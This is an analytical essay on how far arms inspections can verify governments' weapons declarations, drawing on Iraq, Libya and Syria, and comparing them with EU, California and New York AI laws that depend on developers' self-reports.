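That is an improvement, but it still leaves about one chance in four that the country is hiding something. The inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 100 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one store.

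Inspectors can also visit the right site and miss the evidence because someone has moved the weapons or scrubbed the equipment. Suppose they have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a hidden store when they visit a site that has one. The 20 visits might include anywhere from none to five of these sites, and each one included halves the chance of finding nothing. Averaged over all possible selections, the chance of finding at least one store drops to about 41 per cent, and a clean result then leaves the probability of concealment at 37 per cent.

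Other changes to the example matter just as much. Each row below starts from even odds and, except where it says otherwise, keeps the five stores, the 20 random visits and the perfect inspectors:

| Assumption | Chance of finding a store | Probability of concealment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 68% | 24% |
| A visit to a guilty site succeeds half the time | 41% | 37% |
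| A visit to a guilty site succeeds one time in ten | 10% | 47% |
| The country keeps everything at one site | 20% | 44% |
| There is an even chance that no store is on the list of 100 | 34% | 40% |
| Leads narrow the search to 40 sites, which include all five stores | 98% | 2% |

Good leads help most, since with a shortlist of 40, the same 20 visits would almost settle the question. Advance warning that gives a government several days to empty a building might reduce the success rate to one in ten, and a clean result would then be little more informative than one from a declared site.

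All these inputs are illustrative. The figures of 100 and 20 resemble the OPCW's count of suspected locations in Syria and its visits by May 2026, but nobody knows how many of those locations held weapons. The inspectors who found munitions that month had also chosen high-priority sites rather than random ones. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who was 90 per cent sure that a country was cheating should still be 74 per cent sure after the clean result in the first example.

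### Iraq's biological weapons, 1991 to 1995

UN inspectors had broad powers in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's declarations and supervise destruction. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared the site. They could also copy records, interview staff, take samples abroad and photograph sites from the air, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

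Iraq held back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to UNSCOM material published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991.

In its biological declarations, Iraq admitted only to a defensive research programme with a staff of ten, but it had built a plant at Al Hakam to make biological weapons. Iraq later said the plant made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

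Inspectors first visited Iraq's Al Hakam plant in September 1991. Iraq said the plant made animal feed and biological pesticide. The inspectors noticed the air defences around it, its bunker-like buildings and the weak economic case for its supposed products, but a laboratory found no biological warfare agents in samples from the equipment. Inspectors made limited visits in 1992 and 1993 and began regular monitoring in 1994, but still found no proof of weapons work.

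Iraq had had several months to clean its plants before the first biological inspection. The inspectors also assumed that nobody would make dangerous bacteria in a plant with so little protection against leaks, but Iraq had accepted the risk. Al Dawrah, a vaccine plant, had also made biological agents, but the inspectors visited it from 1991 to 1995 and considered it legitimate.

The calculation with a success rate of one half assumes that each visit succeeds or fails independently. Iraq shows why that can be too optimistic, since one mistaken belief can make every visit fail. If there is an even chance that such a belief makes all 20 visits fail, the inspectors' chance of finding a store falls from 41 to 34 per cent.

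### Seventeen tonnes of missing growth medium

The best early evidence came from a material balance. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. Iraq said the purchase was for hospitals, according to an April 1995 report by the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the medium would have lasted about 195 years, though the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

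The packaging did not match Iraq's account either. Hospitals normally buy packs of up to a kilogram, because the medium spoils soon after opening, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which left 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them after the war. It produced documents to support this, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

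This balance was stronger than one based only on a government's production figures, because foreign suppliers also have records of what they sold. It could not show where Iraq had used the medium, but it gave the inspectors a reason to distrust the clean results from Al Hakam. An UNSCOM review in the autumn of 1994 strengthened their suspicion of the plant, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

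On 1 July 1995, under pressure over the growth medium and other evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk. It still denied putting them into weapons.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection changed

On 7 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq told UNSCOM that it had filled 166 bombs (later revised to 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding this. On 20 August an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes of documents, more than half a million pages in all, most of them about the nuclear programme.

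Iraq had admitted to making the agents before Kamel left, and UNSCOM collected the documents two days before interviewing him in Amman on 22 August, the date given in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamel therefore did not personally expose everything. His defection mattered mainly because Iraq's leaders could no longer control what he might reveal. Even without the defection, the inspectors would probably have learned more, but UNSCOM (1995) judged that this would have taken considerable time.

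Iraq therefore hid its bulk production of biological agents for a little over four years, until an investigation of its imports forced a first admission. It hid the filled weapons for about six weeks longer, until the defection.

The documents also showed that Iraq had given a false account of its work on the nerve agent VX. As late as March 1995, Iraq had said it made only laboratory quantities between 1987 and 1988. The new evidence showed that the work had run from 1985 to 1990 and reached industrial scale. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes.

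Two months before the defection, UNSCOM's chairman reported that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. UNSCOM (1999) later acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. UNSCOM had to revise its earlier positive conclusions, which generally took Iraq's declarations at face value.

A weapons accounting can be false even when the numbers add up. Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but the real number was 83. It invented the other six, apparently to help hide undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. Inspectors who looked only for a shortage would have missed this because the false figure made the totals match.

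### Libya's undeclared mustard, 2004 to 2011

Libya's false declaration was smaller and lasted longer. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004, after admitting to its weapons programmes and inviting inspectors in. It declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, all in bulk containers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that Libya also declared about 1,400 tonnes of precursors, more than 3,500 empty bombs and three production facilities.

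Libya destroyed the declared bombs within weeks and destroyed or converted the production facilities over the following years, all under OPCW verification. It began destroying its mustard agent in October 2010 and had destroyed a little over half when the destruction plant broke down in February 2011. CBS News reported that Libya had appeared to outsiders to be complying.

Gaddafi had kept more mustard than he declared, along with a stock of chemical munitions. The rebels who overthrew him in 2011 reported finding undeclared weapons, and their government declared them on 28 November, nearly eight years after Libya joined the Convention. Inspectors confirmed the new declaration the following January, according to the OPCW (2012). They also examined artillery shells at Libya's request and concluded that the country had to declare those too.

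By then, all of this was at Ruwagha, the remote desert depot that also held Libya's declared mustard. Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) reports that the munitions were taken there after their discovery, so their presence at Ruwagha doesn't mean that inspectors had overlooked weapons at a site they knew well. The new government had also told the OPCW of additional sites, so routine inspections had probably never reached the places where the munitions were originally stored.

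The hidden stock was small. An OPCW spokesman would say only that it was "a fraction" of what Gaddafi had declared, and told CBS News that the shells were empty. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) later described some of the undeclared munitions as loaded with mustard. The two descriptions may refer to different batches. The last weapons Libya destroyed, in January 2014, were 517 artillery projectiles, eight aerial bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard, many of which were missing from Gaddafi's declaration.

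A few hundred shells are a much smaller threat than Iraq's anthrax or Syria's sarin, but they are much easier to hide. In 2007, four years before the revolution, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* contrasted Iraq with Libya, where inspections went smoothly and inspectors accepted the declaration. It was reasonable to trust a government that had volunteered its programme more than one that repeatedly obstructed inspectors, but that trust should be reflected in the initial estimate of the chance of concealment. Someone who put that chance at 20 per cent for Libya in 2004 should still have put it at about 20 per cent in 2010, because seven years of clean visits to declared sites provided almost no evidence about what was undeclared.

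Iraq's secrets came out fully only after a defection, Libya's after a revolution, and many of Syria's after its government collapsed. If other governments have hidden weapons and stayed in power, their inspection records may still look clean. These three cases therefore can't show how common false declarations are.

### The false alarm over Iraq in 2003

Iraq had deceived inspectors for four years, so they had good reason to become far more sceptical of it. But after 1995, the remaining gaps in its accounts concerned weapons that no longer existed.

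UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 shells filled with mustard, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Iraq said it had lost the 550 shells after the Gulf War and that their contents would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells and found that the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. In July 1998 they also found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but an Iraqi official took it from the chief inspector before UNSCOM could keep a copy. If the document was right, the accounts were based on the wrong number, and thousands of bombs might have survived.

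UNSCOM was right not to certify that Iraq had disarmed. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information and was obliged to disclose it. UNSCOM could refuse without believing that the missing weapons existed.

The United States and Britain went much further, treating the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and giving the threat from such weapons as their main reason for invading Iraq in March 2003 (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). UNMOVIC's inspectors, who had been back in Iraq since November 2002, had found no significant quantities of banned chemical or biological material. Their chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that many items remained unaccounted for, but in *Notes for the briefing of the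 Security Council* (2003) he warned against assuming that a weapon existed "just because it is unaccounted for".

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. In 1995 Kamel, whose defection exposed Iraq's past lies, had also given UNSCOM a largely accurate account of what was left. He said that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself.

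Bayes' rule explains this mistake too. A gap in the accounts is strong evidence of concealment only if an honest account would probably have no such gap. Starting from even odds, suppose that a country with hidden weapons always leaves gaps:

- If the country kept good records, an honest account might have gaps one time in five. Finding gaps would then raise the probability of concealment to 83 per cent.
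- If the country destroyed its weapons in secret and burned the paperwork, an honest account might have gaps nine times in ten. Finding them would raise the probability only to 53 per cent.

Iraq was much closer to the second case. It had destroyed weapons without inspectors present, along with many of the records, partly to hide what it had once possessed. By 2003 it could not easily have proved the truth even if it had wanted to, and UNMOVIC called such a task "a mission impossible" for many countries. The first lesson in Kelley's (2023) review of disarmament in Iraq, Libya and elsewhere is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed. Similar caution applies to Syria's missing bombs, because evidence disappeared there too.

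How much certainty a government needs also depends on what it plans to do. A one-in-four chance of hidden weapons is a good reason to send more inspectors and withhold a certificate, but a very poor reason to start a war, particularly while inspections are still producing evidence.

In February 2003, Iraq began digging up the site where it said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs. By the time the inspectors left in March, they had verified the remains of 128. They had also received lists of scientists who had helped destroy banned material, including anthrax, but had to leave before interviewing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

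## Whether the 2013 agreement was worth having

The 2013 agreement took about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals away from Assad but left him with enough to kill people with sarin in 2017. It was still better than bombing Syria or doing nothing. But the governments behind it could have got more out of it, and some American officials made it sound more complete than they knew it was.

### The case for the agreement

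Derek Chollet, a senior Pentagon official in 2013, told Lund in *The Long View* (2016) that the agreement had made everyone safer, though he conceded that people could call it "an ugly win". He said the administration's overriding concern at the time was that someone might use Syria's chemical weapons or that they would end up in the wrong hands. By that standard the agreement achieved a great deal. The declared chemicals left the country in the middle of a war, inspectors verified the destruction of every declared production plant, and the United States did not have to launch missile strikes to achieve this.

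It was reasonable to fear that armed groups would get hold of Syria's chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Dealing With Syria's Dangerous Arsenals* describes how guards at a depot might defect to the rebels, be overrun by them, or trade the contents to Hezbollah or al-Qaeda for money or safe passage. In the summer of 2014, as the last chemicals left Syria, Islamic State seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, Kerry later argued that Islamic State could easily have captured the stockpile without the agreement. Islamic State attacked Marea with mustard agent in 2015, so it would probably have used Assad's chemical weapons if it had captured them.

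According to The Century Foundation, the rockets at Ghouta held less than half a ton of sarin in total. Syria declared more than 2,500 times that weight of chemicals, although not all were meant for sarin. Tony Blinken, a former deputy national security adviser, said without the deal Syria "would be awash in chemical weapons", as quoted in Mediaite's *Obama Officials Say They ‘Always Knew’ Assad Didn’t Relinquish All His Chemical Weapons*.

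The agreement also had two benefits that became clear only later. Samples from the surrendered stockpile helped investigators trace the sarin used in 2017 to Syria's programme, and Syria's membership of the Convention obliged the government that replaced Assad to declare and destroy whatever it found.

### The case against it

Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud, part of a programme of deception that continued throughout Assad's nominal compliance. On this account, Assad gave up the chemical weapons he could spare and kept some for use, while Syria remained a party to the convention he was violating.

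Other critics objected to the bargain before anyone knew about the hidden weapons. Brookings' *The U.S.-Russian Deal on Syria* (2013) argued that the deal rewarded Assad for gassing people. Conventional weapons had caused the vast majority of the war's more than 100,000 deaths by then, and he could keep using them without fear of American strikes. Even at the highest estimate, Ghouta accounted for little more than 1 per cent of those deaths. According to Yacoubian's *Critical Junctures in United States Policy toward Syria* (2017), the war had killed 500,000 people by August 2017.

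The agreement also made Assad useful to Washington. An article from The Washington Institute, a think tank, called him an "indispensable partner" because the United States could hardly try to unseat him while relying on his army to hand over the chemicals. In the institute's *Red Line Revisited*, its managing director, Michael Singh, argued that continued chemical attacks had weakened the norm against such weapons. He also argued that the cancelled strikes had damaged American credibility, particularly with allies such as France that had been preparing to take part.

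In 2016, Chollet published a defence of the policy with a subtitle calling it a "massive success". CFR's *The Syria Red Line, Three Years Later* replied that Syria was still using chemical weapons. A Japan Times editorial (2016) said that the policy looked like "outright failure" and that it raised serious questions about the Convention's verification rules.

Many American politicians had a slightly different complaint. Zakaria's *Trump's red lines mean nothing now* quotes Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Lindsey Graham condemning Obama for failing to enforce his "red line", the warning he gave in 2012 against using chemical weapons. Someone could think that Obama should never have drawn the line, or should have enforced it, and still think he was right to accept Russia's offer to have Syria's weapons removed.

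Arms control scholars tend to see the agreement as a limited success. Quillen (2026) calls the disarmament a significant victory but a qualified success in his review of *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a 2025 book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf on how threats and promises affected Assad. The journal article *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* uses the phrase "partial success".

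### Air strikes in 2013

The strikes that Obama called off would have lasted 72 hours. Yacoubian writes that five American destroyers were to fire cruise missiles at more than 50 sites.

They would have destroyed far fewer chemicals than the agreement did. Chollet, cited by The Century Foundation, said the government estimated that air strikes could eliminate 25 to 30 per cent of the arsenal at best. For strikes to destroy more than the 1,300 tonnes that Syria gave up, the whole arsenal would have had to exceed:

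1,300 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 4,300 tonnes

Syria would therefore have had to hide about 3,000 tonnes, more than twice what it declared, for strikes to destroy more than the agreement did. Chollet was defending his own administration's decision, so his estimate of what strikes could destroy may be too low. But even if they could have destroyed 60 per cent of the arsenal, the hidden stock would have had to be almost 900 tonnes. Inspectors have not reported finding anything close to that amount.

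Supporters of strikes mainly wanted to deter further attacks, so the comparison by weight is not quite fair to them. Yacoubian interviewed about 20 former officials and ten outside experts, and concluded that limited strikes, followed immediately by intensive diplomacy, could have reduced the killing. One former official told her that without strikes, Assad learned he could do anything short of a sarin attack. Yacoubian acknowledges that this approach would have been difficult and risky, since the strikes had to frighten Assad and his allies without setting off a wider war. She also wanted Washington to use the threat of force to get the chemicals out, so her proposal amounts to striking first and then seeking much the same agreement.

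Bombing first might have made the agreement harder to get. Moran, Bowen and Knopf argue that a threat works better when the target also believes it will be safe if it complies. In 2013 Russia's backing gave Assad enough confidence to surrender his stocks. Strikes would have made the American threat more believable but weakened any promise of safety, especially as Assad had watched Gaddafi give up his weapons programmes and then fall with NATO's help. Quillen points out that a theory with several such factors can explain almost any outcome after the event, so this argument isn't decisive, but it is a good reason to doubt that Washington could have carried out strikes and still got Assad to give up his weapons.

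It is also unclear whether the US strikes would have happened. In a Reuters poll in August 2013, 60 per cent of respondents opposed them and 9 per cent supported them. The Century Foundation judged that Obama had little chance of winning the vote in the House of Representatives. He might have attacked anyway, but a defeat in Congress would have badly weakened the threat that was pushing Assad to give up his chemical weapons. Rejecting the Russian proposal could easily have led to neither strikes nor disarmament.

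### Doing nothing

Perkovich (2013), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote while the Russian proposal was under consideration that disarmament would be better than either military action or no action. The comparison with no action is easier to defend. If the United States had done nothing, Assad would have kept all his chemicals and the equipment for mixing them, and would have faced no consequences for the worst chemical attack of the war. The agreement also kept the United States out of another war in the Middle East, which was the main attraction of inaction.

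### Firmer enforcement

In *Can Syria's Chemical Arsenal Be Destroyed?* (2013), Andrew Weiss, a Russia specialist, warned that Moscow and Washington would find it hard to agree on consequences if Assad cheated, and they never agreed on any specific ones. Michael McFaul, Obama's former ambassador to Russia, said the Khan Shaykhun attack showed the danger of making deals with dictators without "a comprehensive, invasive and permanent inspection regime", according to Business Insider.

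Russia would not have accepted automatic penalties in the Security Council resolution, but the United States could have announced its own. It could have said in September 2013 that any chemical attack, including one with chlorine, would bring specific sanctions or a strike on the airbase responsible. The warning would have been worth little unless Obama was prepared to act on it, and he had just shown how reluctant he was.

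Governments could also have pressed Syria harder under the existing rules, by requesting a challenge inspection or setting a deadline years before 2020. These steps might not have worked, but the declared chemicals could still have been removed. Of the four alternatives, only the same agreement with firmer follow-up looks clearly better than what happened.

### Longer talks for fuller access

When Kerry first suggested in London that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons, he also asked for "a full and total accounting". Syria never gave one, which might suggest that the negotiators should have held out for better terms.

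Inspectors already had the right to go anywhere, and after a few more weeks of talks in Geneva they would still have depended on the Syrian government for protection. During those weeks, the chemicals would have stayed where they were while support in Congress for strikes collapsed.

Longer talks might have won narrower, more useful concessions, such as interviews with programme staff outside Syria or the original production logs before they could be lost. It would have been better, though, to demand these while Syria was shipping out its chemicals, when the threat of strikes was still recent.

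### Did removal reduce sarin attacks?

Investigators have not identified any sarin attack between June 2014, when the last declared chemicals left Syria, and March 2017. Assad had a strong motive to use sarin in that period. A former White House adviser told Yacoubian that Assad nearly lost power in 2015. If his army had still had hundreds of tonnes of ingredients, it might well have used them then, but it had reason to save any small reserve it had kept secretly. The 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun was also much less deadly than the one on Ghouta.

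Comparing later attacks only with Ghouta exaggerates the improvement, because Ghouta was exceptional even before the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons* describes the attacks that preceded it as low-level. Some of the improvement may also have had causes other than a shortage of sarin. From September 2015, Russian aircraft gave Assad another way to hold off the rebels, and fear of exposure may have restrained him as much as the shortage did.

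Removing 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals could limit how often and for how long Assad used sarin, but it could not rule out another massacre. If half a tonne of sarin was enough for Ghouta, a hidden reserve of two tonnes could have supplied four attacks of that size. The removal probably reduced the number of sarin attacks, though nobody can say by how many.

### Did the agreement encourage chlorine attacks?

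On 11 April 2014, seven months after the agreement, activists in Kafr Zeita reported that a helicopter had dropped poisonous gas, the first of many such reports. According to Quillen, repeated chlorine attacks drew little international response, and until the Douma attack only sarin carried a serious risk of military strikes. Assad therefore had good reason to use chlorine instead.

The timing of the attacks supports this. The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in late April 2014. The Century Foundation notes that reports of gas attacks fell markedly from May to July and rose again in August. The Syrian government may have paused to see whether the investigation would lead to a penalty, and resumed when it did not. But three months is a short period, and the fighting may have shifted for other reasons.

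The American broadcaster VOA said in a fact check that the 2013 agreement did not include chlorine. That is only partly right, because the threat in Resolution 2118 covered any chemical weapon, including chlorine dropped on a town. Although the text had no gap for chlorine, Assad could see one in how governments responded.

The agreement probably pushed Assad from sarin towards chlorine, which is likely to have saved lives. The Century Foundation cites an opposition-friendly count of about 130 reported government chlorine attacks over two years, with around 70 deaths. That count leaves out the injured and the people who fled their homes or shelters. Tolerating chlorine attacks also did lasting damage, because each unpunished attack made the next one easier to order. But without the agreement, Assad could have used chlorine as well as his full stock of sarin.

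### What hindsight changes

In early 2017 The Century Foundation defended the agreement partly by arguing that, if Assad had kept any of the poisons, he had "so far not dared to use them". Within weeks the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah. Defenders can no longer make that argument, and the bombs, rockets and sarin ingredients that inspectors found in May 2026 make it even harder to describe the hidden weapons as leftovers.

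Evidence that Syria hid part of its chemical weapons program doesn't make the alternatives to the agreement look any better. Blinken said in 2017, "We always knew we had not gotten everything." Officials who expected some cheating have little reason to change their judgment unless Syria hid much more than they assumed, which is still possible. According to the United Nations' record, France told the Security Council in June 2026 that the search was "only just beginning" to show how much Assad had hidden. Finding a large store of finished nerve agent would greatly strengthen the case that governments should have enforced the agreement harder, but it would not show that they could have found and destroyed that store with missiles in 2013.

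The collapse of Assad's government in December 2024 counts in the agreement's favour. Assad did not use chemical weapons as his enemies approached the capital, which Moran, Bowen and Knopf attribute to the speed of his fall and the weakness of his army. An army that weak could not have guarded a dozen depots holding 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. If the original stockpile had still been in place, looters could have taken far more, and the Israeli air strikes that followed could have released far more. American officials had worried about this kind of collapse in 2013, although they expected it much sooner.

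The new government's cooperation deserves less weight in judging the original decision, because nobody in Geneva could have counted on it. If Assad had stayed in power, the hidden weapons might never have been found.

### The harm of overstating the success

In July 2014 Kerry said in a television interview that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out". A few weeks earlier he had been more careful, referring only to "declared chemicals". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the broader claim "Mostly True" but withdrew the rating after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, as Greenberg explained in *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons* (2017).

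Obama had less excuse for telling CBS, five days before he left office in January 2017, that "Assad got rid of his chemical weapons". VOA's fact check compares that claim with his own administration's earlier statements. In February 2016 his director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that Syria had not declared its whole programme, and two months later the State Department reported that Syria was violating the Convention. Susan Rice, his national security adviser, was more careful in January 2017, when she spoke of the chemical weapons "that were known".

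Kerry, Üzümcü and UN officials had all publicly raised doubts about the agreement's success before the press took up the issue in 2015, but their caveats attracted less attention than the figure of 100 per cent. A 2016 article from FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank, therefore goes too far in claiming that almost nobody in the United States had publicly doubted the success story until then.

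It is hard to show that these claims led to deaths, because the officials who decided policy had seen the intelligence and knew not to rely on them. The claims more likely weakened the pressure on Syria. A government that has announced the end of a chemical arsenal may be reluctant to demand an inspection that might embarrass it by finding more. No published document shows that this motive held Washington back, but it would have discouraged a demand for inspection, as would the fear of a standoff with Damascus.

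The overstatement also hurt the case for later agreements. Supporters of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had cited Syria as evidence that such a deal could hold, according to The Hill's *With Syria chemical attack, another Obama foreign policy deal fails hard*. After Khan Shaykhun, that article cited Assad's cheating as a reason to reassess such claims. Obama could have avoided much of this by saying that Syria had given up a very large stockpile and had probably kept some back. His own officials already believed this, and it would have been a good defence of the agreement.

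## AI rules and treaty proposals that rest on declarations

Laws on advanced AI resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention in that developers report on their own models and officials decide whether to accept the reports. By December 2026 the European Union and California had such rules in force, and New York's were due to take effect in January 2027. All three let officials punish a developer for a false or missing report. None requires a complete inventory like the one Syria had to submit in 2013, so a developer can legally leave out a good deal.

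### Counting a training run

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. In a training run, a developer's computers process huge amounts of data and adjust those numbers until the model does its tasks well. The largest runs use many thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do many calculations at once. Companies keep these chips in data centres, which are buildings with enough power and cooling to run them together.

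Regulators measure the size of a run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The total is roughly:

number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The American states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

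A developer knows this number before anyone knows what the model can do, so it is convenient to use in a law. But it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects the computing needed for a dangerous model to fall. It has therefore proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

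### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* explains that the developer may also argue that its model should not be classified this way.

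The two weeks can start before training ends. According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing in advance.

The Commission can ask for documents and for access to the model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that refuses such a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether on purpose or through negligence. These powers give the Commission a fair chance of finding errors in what a developer reports about a declared model.

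The Act also lets the Commission designate a model that nobody has declared, if the Commission "becomes aware" of it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission, but the panel has to hear of the model first. This leaves the Commission in much the same position as the OPCW's Secretariat was in with undeclared sites in Syria.

A developer can also lawfully leave some models undeclared. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that trains a very capable model for sale must notify the Commission, perhaps before training ends, but it can argue that it owes no notification if it trains the same model for its own research. The duty depends partly on what the developer plans to do with the model, which an outsider would find hard to check.

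The details of incident reporting come largely from Commission guidelines and a Code of Practice, neither of which is binding. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that the Commission will focus on whether companies that signed the code follow it, and that it has told these companies they can count on "increased trust". Volunteers do deserve somewhat more trust, but Libya also disclosed its weapons programme voluntarily, and Gaddafi kept back mustard agent and shells.

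### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

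They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule, they send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover some of the unreleased models that the EU Act leaves out, although the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

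*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The law is much weaker on verification. It doesn't require outside audits, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no inspectors to send into a company. The report calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

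SB 53 gives the state some sources of information that the developer does not control. It protects certain employees who report dangers and lets members of the public report incidents. Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq suggests that insiders could matter more than the published documents.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law close to California's.

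From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

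The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

New York's main advantage over California is a dedicated regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules will determine how far the office tests what developers file.

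| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What developers report | Models above the threshold; serious incidents | Safety framework, new models, incidents, summaries of internal risks | Disclosures to the state, risk documents, incidents |
| Main deadline | Two weeks to notify a model | 15 days for an incident, 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours for an incident |
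| Who can check | The Commission, with access to documents and models | The Attorney General, who enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General seeks penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face an EU fine of €1.5 billion for a misleading answer, but California could seek at most $1 million for a single violation. A company might well pay the California penalty to avoid admitting something embarrassing just before it releases a model.

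None of the three laws requires a developer to list all its chips, data centres and training runs. A company that reports only particular models and incidents gives officials far fewer figures to compare than Syria's declaration gave the OPCW.

### A broader American rule, withdrawn in 2025

In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their safety tests and how they protected the finished models. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

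Officials could have used the reports on clusters and training runs to compare a company's capacity with the work it declared, as in a material balance. The order did not create inspectors to check either figure.

Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by late November 2026, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Meanwhile, Washington has relied on voluntary arrangements, including an August 2026 framework for government review of models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

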